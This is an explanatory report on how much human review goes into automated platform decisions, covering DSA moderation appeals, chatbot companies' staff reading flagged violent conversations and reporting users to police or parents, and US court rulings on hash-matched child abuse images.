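Some moderators did work at roughly the ten-second pace. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) described outsourced Facebook moderators who had only a few seconds for each item. Low-paid workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day. A moderator who handles 3,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has less than ten seconds for each, even without breaks. Another algorithm then checked the workers' decisions for consistency.

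Wagner called such arrangements "quasi-automation", meaning an otherwise fully automated system in which humans serve as a rubber stamp. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canadian legislators used the same term and said the human part takes "three to five seconds".

Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Several resemble the regulators' tests of a reviewer's time, training, information and authority. Wagner also asked how much psychological support reviewers receive, and whether the system serves them or they have to adapt to it.

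Wagner's most unusual criterion is liability. If a worker carries a great deal of legal responsibility for failures, the company may have given them the job mainly to take the blame. Wagner also thought that reviewers should regularly change the software's decisions. This criterion is less convincing for spam, where a careful reviewer might rightly agree with the software all day.

Wagner's evidence on moderators came mostly from accounts published between 2012 and 2017, but Griffin and Stallman still described rigid workflows and demanding quotas in 2024. Meta says its reviewers receive in-depth training, often specialise in a region or type of violation, and can use tools that highlight slurs and explain local terms. Both descriptions could be true, since well-trained reviewers can still have too little time.

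The companies' DSA reports don't give the time reviewers spend on each notice. Meta reports a median of 9.2 hours between receiving a notice of illegal content on Facebook and taking action. That figure mostly measures how long the notice waited, and a reviewer might have spent four seconds or forty minutes on it.

Platforms no longer need a person to rubber-stamp most removals, because the DSA lets them openly leave those decisions to software. TikTok does so for nearly all of its removals. A token reviewer is now most useful to a company at the complaint stage, where the law requires staff to play some part.

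TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in August 2026, a fall of 41%, although changes in the reporting rules may account for some of the difference. Meta says it uses AI to extend the capacity of its human reviewers. AI could give reviewers more time for difficult complaints, but a company could just as easily use it to save money by employing fewer reviewers.

A platform can also reduce complaints by moderating less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, reports that the organisation Digitalt Ansvar found Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Removing fewer posts reduces wrongful removals but also leaves more harmful posts up.

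### Six people for Estonian

Reviewers are hardly "appropriately qualified" if they can't read the post. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian. It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024). At five minutes per complaint, six people could review about 8,600 Estonian complaints a month, but only if they did nothing else.

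The newer reports make it hard to compare moderator numbers across languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, and that only 4% worked exclusively in English. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language, and did not explain why. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

Translation software can help a reviewer with a simple product listing. It is less reliable for sarcasm or for insults that a minority has reclaimed, and those are the cases in which a human is supposed to do better than automated moderation. Before relying on translated text, a platform could test whether reviewers who use it reach the same decisions as native speakers.

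### When an outsider asks to see the post

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that can review a platform's decision under Article 21 of the DSA, and it is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. Its reviews took 65 days on average. Its decisions don't bind the platform.

Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in 2,907 cases in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It overturned 52% of the removals it examined and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. A Czech photographer, for example, complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults, and Meta did so in March.

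Users who go to an outside body are probably more determined than most and may have better cases, so 59% is not an error rate for moderation in general. But these posts show that a person with enough time can often reach a different decision from the platform, even when both apply the same rules.

Maynard reports a much higher rate across all the dispute bodies and very large platforms, with 85.5% of decided disputes going against the platform in the second half of 2025. Many of those platforms may have lost because they did not provide the content. Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default if it hasn't received the content after 30 days, and it did so in 7,378 cases. Including those cases, it ruled against platforms 88% of the time. The Commission's figure for the first half of 2025 was 52% of closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which is much closer to the centre's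 rate when it could see the content.

### Banned accounts

During 2025 many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram. Some said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation, and some got their accounts back only after journalists contacted the company.

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of them within its scope. It doesn't handle disputes about child sexual abuse material, so a user wrongly accused of sharing such material can't use this body to contest one of the most damaging accusations a platform can make.

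The centre could examine the content in fewer than 150 account cases, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions. That rate may not apply to the thousands of other cases, because the platforms were more likely to hand over material that was easy to find or supported their decision. For most of the rest, they didn't supply the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. Sometimes they sent the user's profile text instead or said they couldn't locate the post.

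If a platform can't find the post behind a ban, it is unclear what a reviewer could have checked when the user complained. The platform may have deleted the post after an earlier review, or the team that answers outside requests may not have access to the right records, but neither explanation helps the user. To make its human review credible, a platform should at least keep the post for as long as the user can challenge the ban.

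In a decision by default, the centre rules for the user without having reviewed the ban. The platform can decline to follow the ruling, so the account may not be restored. Frustrated users write to the centre every week.

The number of human reviewers a platform needs depends on how many complaints it receives, not on how many accounts it acts against. Trujillo and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of Meta's entries in the public database concerned accounts, or roughly 178 million in six months. Many of these were presumably fake accounts whose creators would never complain. At an hour each, four full-time reviewers could have reviewed the 5,000 eligible disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe in about ten months, though platforms surely receive far more complaints directly.

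Meta set up the Oversight Board to review a selection of its moderation decisions. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board will for the first time examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts. It can't hear every banned user's case, but it could recommend how much of each case a reviewer should see.

### A complaint form without room for an explanation

The European Commission's preliminary view is that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users explain themselves or submit evidence when they appeal, according to EUbusiness. If the Commission confirms a breach, Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

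Without the user's explanation, a second reviewer has little more information than the first. A photo of a wound may look like gore until the user explains that it illustrates a first-aid course. Even a patient reviewer with full authority can't consider that explanation if the complaint form has no space for it.

The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating X under Article 20 of the DSA. It is examining whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove something they have reported, whether X tells them about the outcome and their right to appeal, and whether its complaint system is easy to use. *Coimisiún na Meán begins investigation into the social media platform X* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the regulator opened the investigation in November 2025 after its own staff, a non-governmental organisation and a user raised concerns.

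Both cases are about whether users can complain effectively, and neither directly tests how much a human reviewer has to do. Better complaint forms would make that question harder to avoid. A 100-word explanation takes about 30 seconds to read, three times as long as a ten-second review of the whole complaint.

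## Chatbot safety alerts: staff who read flagged conversations

On social media, a person often reviews a case only after a user complains. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, step in earlier, when software flags a conversation as dangerous. The user doesn't ask for this alert-triggered review and may not know it is happening, but it can lead to a ban or a police visit.

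### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks for signs of violence. Software analyses what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless, as well as reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise copies of known files. When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.

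In principle, this reviewer has much better information than a fraud reviewer who sees only a risk score. Someone who asks how to hide a body may be writing a crime novel, and the previous twenty messages will usually make that obvious.

The policy allows for several outcomes:

| Outcome | When OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|
| No action | The activity is low-risk or breaks no rule |
| Ban | The user has committed a serious violation, such as using ChatGPT to help plan violence |
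| Deeper investigation | The case shows signs of potentially serious harm in the real world |
| Message to a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress |
| Report to the police | The conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others |

OpenAI tells banned users, who can appeal, that they have broken its rules. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Reviewers don't need to find a stated target, weapon and date before the company contacts the police, because people who plan violence may not mention all of these to a chatbot.

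On 30 October 2026, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Ending a chat has little effect on the user, so it seems reasonable to leave that to software. A long account pause could matter more to someone who works with ChatGPT every day.

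Anthropic's procedure is harder to describe, because much of the public information comes from police files. In a Florida case, investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors its platform for key phrases and potentially threatening content. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, a human review team read the most severe messages and reported them. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

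That wording is broader than OpenAI's threshold because it includes damage to property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But it covers only when Anthropic may contact the police, not when it will. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who makes the decision, how quickly they make it, or what happens to conversations that fall short of the threshold.

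### An account banned eight months before a shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account.

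On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed six more people, injured 27 and took her own life.

OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which confirmed the contact in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The company said that in 2025 the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", as quoted in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

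Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary admitted that OpenAI would have reported the account under its current criteria for contacting the police, which it had since made more flexible, and that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding returning banned users, but it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

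O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the software's alert thresholds. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter, writing that an apology was "necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" (Fortune, 2026).

Victims and their families sued OpenAI and Altman. Thirty more plaintiffs joined them around the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

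Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection under the First Amendment of the US constitution as books and video games. It also asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. A California judge has since ordered the release of the conversations, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026). By then the provincial government was among the plaintiffs.

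### Did the reviewers fail, or the threshold?

In the June 2025 review, software found the account, people read the messages, and about a dozen of them argued about what to do. This was far more than rubber-stamping, and probably few of the drivers whose accounts Uber closed received as much attention.

The reporting threshold looks like the weaker part of the process. O'Leary said staff had looked for "credible and imminent planning", but the attack came eight months later. If Van Rootselaar hadn't yet chosen a time or place, a careful reviewer could have considered the danger real and still concluded, correctly, that it wasn't imminent. OpenAI says it would report the same account today, which supports this reading because only the criteria have changed. The statement is somewhat weak evidence, though, since OpenAI could hardly have told grieving families that it would make the same decision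 again.

The threshold also doesn't fully explain the outcome, because employees who applied the same rule disagreed about the result and so must have had some room for judgement. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm, emphasises that some employees wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. On this account, the most worried employees lacked the authority to act, which British and Dutch regulators want reviewers to have.

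There are good reasons to involve senior staff before sending the police to someone's home. But a manager who overrules a reviewer should have read the conversation too, and it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's managers did. The release of the chats should let outsiders judge how alarming they were, but the court would need the company's internal messages to learn what the employees thought of them.

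A ban was also an odd response to a person who might be dangerous. It stopped Van Rootselaar from using one account, but it warned nobody and made it harder for OpenAI to notice if the messages became more specific. The second account shows how easily a banned user can come back.

OpenAI may have missed another chance to report the account when it changed its criteria for calling the police. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention anyone rereading old cases under the new criteria. Staff had already found and discussed this account, so checking it again would have taken little time. A company that lowers its threshold for calling the police should recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one.

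Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have visited, found nothing they could act on and left. But the police can check things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether officers have been there before. The employees at OpenAI had to judge from text alone how credible the danger was.

### More than 200 reports in three months

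In a post on 30 October, OpenAI said it had reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (examined in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said these reports were helping to disrupt violent plots. It didn't say how many led to an arrest, which countries they went to or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

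The number is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It is large compared with the 28 emergency requests for user data that OpenAI received from governments in the first half of the year, as listed in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to contact the authorities about urgent dangers more often than they contact OpenAI. (Its reports of child abuse material, which follow a different procedure, run to more than 100,000 every six months.)

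OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of its reports making a difference. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The arrest must therefore have been in June, so OpenAI probably made this report before the quarter it was describing.

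The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious fault, because a question like "And then what would he do?" means something different in a story the chatbot is helping to write than it does in a plan. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read a message in context because software may miss the intent behind it, and the police need that context too.

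### Anthropic and threats against itself

Anthropic has published no comparable total, but several of its cases have become public.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking. According to Brinsa, a spokesperson said, "This is our safeguards process working as intended."

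On 26 September a woman in Florida told Claude she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary.

On 24 November a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic alerted the FBI immediately, and the FBI asked the Korean police for help. Officers searched his apartment on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives and closed the investigation on the spot, according to Moon's *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (2026). New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the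 search.

The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records obtained by another local outlet. Anthropic had reported threats against its staff or offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times during the year. In five of these cases, the user had made the threat in a conversation with Claude or customer support, and Anthropic gave the police details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.

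Some of Anthropic's security staff doubted the threats they reported. On 29 July a user told Claude that they would take 20 pounds of explosives to the company's office that afternoon. Anthropic filed its report the next day, after the time of the threatened attack had passed, and the analyst who spoke to the police didn't consider the threat credible. The employee who reported the August threat wasn't worried for his own safety, but said the company wanted the incident documented.

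Anthropic called the police even though its analyst thought the danger wasn't real, whereas in June 2025 OpenAI didn't call them even though some of its employees thought the danger was real. In both cases someone read the conversation carefully enough to form an opinion, but that opinion didn't determine the outcome.

Anthropic's caution is understandable. Brinsa notes that only days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. Still, a company that reviews threats against itself isn't a neutral judge, and its incentives favour reporting. If it doesn't report someone who then attacks, people may die and their families may sue. The company loses almost nothing by reporting a harmless person, who then has to deal with the police.

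In one of the five cases, a customer in Oklahoma who had spent more than $1,000 on credits wanted a refund in June and couldn't get past the support chatbot to a person. He wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and told the police the threat was credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later agreed that Anthropic had been right to report him, and he kept his account. A support agent who could approve refunds might have prevented the episode.

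### A diary that strangers can read

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes how OpenAI's silence before the tragedy led people to demand more reporting, but also started a debate about corporate and government surveillance. The objections to more reporting are fairly strong.

People tell chatbots things that they wouldn't post in public. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, observes that the woman in Florida apparently didn't know that employees could read her chats. Her sheriff concluded that users "are never truly anonymous". If people believe this, some will stop describing violent thoughts to chatbots. They may include people who would never act on those thoughts and might have taken a chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

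It is also unclear whether someone who writes to a chatbot has threatened anyone. A threat normally frightens the person who receives it, and the sheriff's office learned of the Florida messages only because Anthropic passed them on. The Korean police are considering whether they can charge the man, since he made his threats to an AI rather than publicly. Such messages can still be good evidence of danger without being a crime, and a short visit from the police may then be a better response than a prosecution.

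A user can appeal an account ban but has no similar remedy for a report to the police. By the time the user finds out about the report, officers may already have searched the user's apartment, and a successful appeal wouldn't undo the search. The review before the report therefore has to be good.

OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access to users' information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It says it consults civil liberties experts and investigates only a small subset of cases in depth. Anthropic points to its process and discloses in its privacy policy that it may share data. Both companies address who may read a conversation better than when a company should report it, and OpenAI's confidentiality rules do little to protect a user once the FBI has their messages.

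Publishing an exact threshold might help dangerous people stay just below it. But a company could publish how many users it reported, how many of those reports led the police to find a real danger, and how long each stage took, without helping anyone evade detection. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company hasn't committed to including the number of reports to police by country or the number of bans.

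Human review would also be more credible if the reviewer wrote down why the danger does or doesn't seem real, and the police received that assessment with both sides of the conversation. If Anthropic's analyst thinks a bomb threat is empty, officers should know that before they decide whether to bring a tactical unit. For threats against the company itself, it would help if someone outside the security team, and preferably outside the company, made the decision.

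### Alerts to parents

OpenAI can alert a teenager's parents, a less frightening step than contacting the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their child's, though they can't read the conversations. If the software and then trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, sharing only what they need to support their child.

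The threshold for alerting a parent is lower than for alerting the police, which makes sense because a mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit. But it can still do harm. A teenager who has told ChatGPT about being gay, or about a violent father, might have good reason to keep the conversation private. A reviewer can notice this and leave out details, or decide that a parent is the wrong person to tell. They can also recognise that a teenager's message about poison comes from an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

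Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for temporary pauses (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

Human review takes time, and OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for an alert. If a teenager writes at eleven at night about taking pills, an accurate message at nine the next morning may be useless. This is a decent argument for letting software alert the parents immediately in the most urgent cases, with a reviewer following up to correct the alert or add detail. A false alarm would mostly mean some lost sleep for a worried parent and some lost trust for a teenager. Acting first is therefore easier to justify here than in Uber's fraud blocks, where it cost an honest driver a night's income.

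That argument holds only if false alarms are rare. Parents who receive weekly alerts about song lyrics will stop opening them. The teenager may also unlink the account or move to a chatbot with no alerts. Tech Policy Press questions OpenAI's assumption that safety and privacy are in tension for teenagers. With alerts, the two partly go together, since a teenager who trusts the system not to overreact is more likely to keep using it.

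### Two alerts in 450 prompts

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. In October Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, called the product an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

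Common Sense Media's testers used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Across 450 prompts on teen safety, they received two parental alerts. OpenAI disputes the assessment.

Two out of 450 is 0.4%, but the share of emergencies that OpenAI caught depends on how many of the prompts deserved an alert. The system caught 4% if 50 did, or 20% if only ten did. Both figures would be poor for a feature that parents may rely on, but a parent should worry much more about 4%.

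The test also can't show at which stage the missing alerts were dropped. The software may never have flagged the prompts. Or it may have flagged many of them, and reviewers may have seen the same "teenager" go through one crisis after another and concluded that it was a test, which would be good reviewing. OpenAI could settle the question by checking its records for the test accounts and publishing how many prompts reached a reviewer.

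Even when the software works well, parents receive an alert only if their teenager's account is linked and a reviewer passes on the flagged conversation. Suppose half of teenagers in serious distress have linked accounts, the software flags 60% of their conversations, and reviewers pass on 80% of those. The parents of only 24% of teenagers in serious distress would receive an alert. If reviewers passed on every flagged conversation, this would rise to 30%.

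### The filter decides what the human sees

The same limit applies to violent threats, and is more severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, and 100 of them contain a real threat. Its engineers can choose a loose or strict setting for the software that filters conversations. The loose setting catches 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The strict setting catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.001%. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

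| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Alerts for reviewers | about 100,090 | about 1,060 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.09% | 5.7% |
| Real threats no reviewer sees | 10 | 40 |

There are a million harmless conversations for every real threat, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,100 false alarms for each threat the filter finds. A reviewer who reads 100 flagged conversations a day would see a real threat about once every 11 working days. With the strict filter, the same reviewer would see five or six a day.

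The strict filter costs much less to staff because reviewers have about a hundredth as much to read. It also protects innocent users. If reviewers mistakenly report 1% of the harmless conversations they read, the loose filter leads to about 1,000 pointless police reports and the strict one to about ten.

But it also leaves 30 more real threats unread. Reviewers cannot make up for this, however much training, time or authority they have, because they never see those conversations.

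Reviewers might not find more threats with the loose filter. Suppose those who work through 100,000 alerts are so hurried that they recognise only half of the 90 real threats, or 45. If reviewers with 1,060 alerts recognise 90% of the 60 real threats among them, they find 54. A company that loosens its filter without hiring more reviewers could therefore report more innocent people to the police and fewer dangerous ones.

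A company can partly avoid this trade-off by keeping the loose filter and having a slower, more capable model reread the 100,090 alerts. If that model keeps 95% of the real threats and discards 98% of the harmless conversations, reviewers receive about 2,090 alerts, including 85 or 86 real threats. That is far better than the strict filter, though reviewers have about twice as much to read. But the second model would also discard four or five real threats before any person saw them.

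A company can't easily discover what its filter misses. User complaints can reveal wrongful bans but not undetected threats. Random checks hardly help either. With the strict filter, 40 real threats remain among almost 100 million unflagged conversations, so staff would have to read about 2.5 million on average to find one. The company can plant realistic test conversations, as Common Sense Media did from outside and as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for other kinds of review. It can also check after every known attack whether the attacker had an account and whether the software flagged it. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account in much that way after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

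## Detection of child abuse images: what changes when a person looks

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a person reads a violent conversation before the company reports it to the police. But companies send many reports of suspected child abuse images without anyone opening the file. In much of the United States, whether someone at the company opened the file determines whether the police need a warrant to look at the image.

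### Fingerprints and classifiers

Hash matching finds copies of images that a person has already identified. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described how Google does it. Employees trained on the legal definition look at a suspicious image and, if they think it shows child sexual abuse, put it in one of four categories, such as "A1" for a sex act involving a child who hasn't reached puberty. Software then turns the file into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies it. Google stores the hash, though apparently not the image, and compares it with the hashes of files that users upload.

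With an exact hash, any change to the file produces a different string. Two different files have less than a one in a billion chance of sharing a hash, according to an estimate cited in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). But someone can evade an exact hash by cropping the picture, so companies also use looser matching. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, released in 2009, recognises slightly altered images. Looser matching finds more copies, but the one-in-a-billion figure does not apply to it.

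Unlike hash matching, a classifier can judge images that nobody has identified before, so it can lead the police to a child not yet known to be in danger. Google built one in 2018 and trained it on both illegal and innocent images so that it wouldn't flag babies in the bath, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

The two methods go wrong in different ways. Exact matching fails mainly when an employee has mislabelled the original image, because the software then flags every copy of it. Correcting that one label would fix the error for all the copies. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) cites a case in which Facebook reported a match to an image that didn't meet the legal definition of abuse material.

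A classifier's mistakes are scattered across unrelated photos. If it wrongly flagged one innocent photo in 100,000, a service that scanned a billion innocent photos would wrongly flag 10,000, and someone would have to look at every flagged photo to find them. A human check is therefore much more useful after a classifier than after an exact match.

### From the platform to a detective

US law doesn't require companies to search for abuse images, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC passes the reports on to the police, often through a regional task force.

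The first person to open the file may be at the company, at NCMEC or at the police station. NCMEC received 29.3 million reports in 2021, and The New York Times put the number of NCMEC analysts at 40, which works out to about 2,000 reports per analyst per day. Most reports concern images already in circulation, so the analysts concentrate on possible new victims.

Human review can be patchy even within one report, as the Lowers case shows. In September 2019 a user uploaded 156 files to Google Drive, and Google's software matched all of them to known hashes. A Google reviewer and an NCMEC employee opened the same 31 files, and nobody at either organisation opened the other 125. The report then spent half a year at a sheriff's office in the wrong part of Virginia. When it reached the right police department, a detective opened at least three of the 125 without a warrant.

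### Four attachments that nobody had opened

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant as long as they go no further.

The Supreme Court set the limits of the private search doctrine in two cases about parcels. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a damaged package and found white powder, so federal agents could look inside without a warrant. In *Walter* (1980), people who received a parcel by mistake had read the explicit descriptions on some film boxes but hadn't managed to watch the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to screen them.

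In June 2015 Google's software matched four email attachments in Luke Wilson's account to known abuse images. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of the images to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. A federal court convicted Wilson and sentenced him to 11 years.

The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that the agent should have obtained a warrant before opening the attachments. Google's report had conveyed little more than the label "A1", which gave the agent even less information than the film boxes in *Walter* had given the FBI. By opening the files, the agent learned what the images showed and intruded on Wilson's privacy further than anyone had before. A Google employee had once seen what were supposedly the same images in other people's files, but that didn't reduce Wilson's privacy in his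 own.

The court vacated Wilson's federal conviction. But Sullivan notes that he remained in prison on a state sentence of 45 years to life. A California court had found the same search lawful.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) likewise rejected a warrantless search of a file that only software had examined. The court thought the software's match might well justify a warrant but couldn't replace one, as Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th* (2024) explains. The Fourth Circuit took the same position in *Lowers* in March 2026, adding that prosecutors had presented no evidence of how reliable Google's matching was.

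### Is the fingerprint as good as the picture?

Other appeals courts disagree. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) reasoned that hash matching is almost perfectly accurate and that a person has already looked at the original. They concluded that an officer who opens an identical copy learns nothing the private search hadn't already revealed.

The Eleventh Circuit agreed in July 2026. Google had reported four files from Richard Brillhart's email accounts, three after a human review and one after a hash match alone. The court rejected the comparison with film boxes because a label only describes the contents, while software computes a hash from the file's own data. It also thought a computer comparing hashes was less likely to make a mistake than a person comparing two pictures.

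That argument is fairly strong for exact copies, but a Google affidavit in the Lowers case described a search for "exact or very similar" images. The argument is weaker on whether the original label was correct, because an accurate match repeats any mistake the first reviewer made.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), decided three weeks after Brillhart, dealt with inexact matches. Google's video software flags a file if any part of it resembles known material, even in slightly modified form. Google had sent 19 reports about Stephen Johnson, listing some 220 files, and no person at Google or NCMEC had opened any of the files. The court knew of no ruling that applied the private search doctrine to inexact matches. It left open whether the doctrine applies to them and upheld the conviction because the detective had later relied in good faith on a magistrate judge who said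 no warrant was necessary.

One of the judges, A. Raymond Randolph, would have gone further. He thought Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these files because Google tells its users that it looks for such material and reports it. He compared the search to a police dog smelling drugs ("Dogs are not human and neither are algorithms") and thought it didn't matter that no human had looked.

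| Defendant | Files Google reported | Files Google staff opened | Did police need a warrant for the unopened files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (2021) | 4 | None | Yes |
| Lowers (2026) | 156 | 31 | Yes |
| Brillhart (2026) | 4 | 3 | No |
| Johnson (2026) | About 220 | None | Left open |

None of these rulings gives the police much support for opening a new image that only a classifier has flagged. Even the Eleventh Circuit relied on the fact that a person had already seen the same image, and it declined to decide whether a private search must involve a human.

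### What opening the file decides

In the states covered by the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, police can open a file without a warrant if a platform employee has already opened it. If nobody has, they need a warrant unless there is an emergency or another exception applies. Google states in its reports whether anyone viewed the file, so a detective can usually tell which rule applies.

This is a far simpler test than the one European regulators apply to Uber's fraud reviewers. Nobody has to find out whether the employee had the authority to disagree with the software, or agreed with it 98 times in 100. But the test depends on what the reviewer saw rather than how well they judged it, so a two-second glance at an image probably has the same legal effect as ten minutes of consideration.

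Human review can also work against the user. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement is supposed to protect the person concerned. Here it may do so if the reviewer notices a mistake and sends no report. But if the reviewer agrees with the software, the user loses a protection, because the search no longer needs a judge's approval.

Courts have been reluctant to let defendants benefit from violations of this rule. Maher's conviction stood although the search was improper, as Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports. Lowers also lost, because the police had found the decisive evidence months later and by other routes. Officers could reasonably misunderstand the rule while it was unsettled, but courts should find that excuse harder to accept where the appeals court has now settled it.

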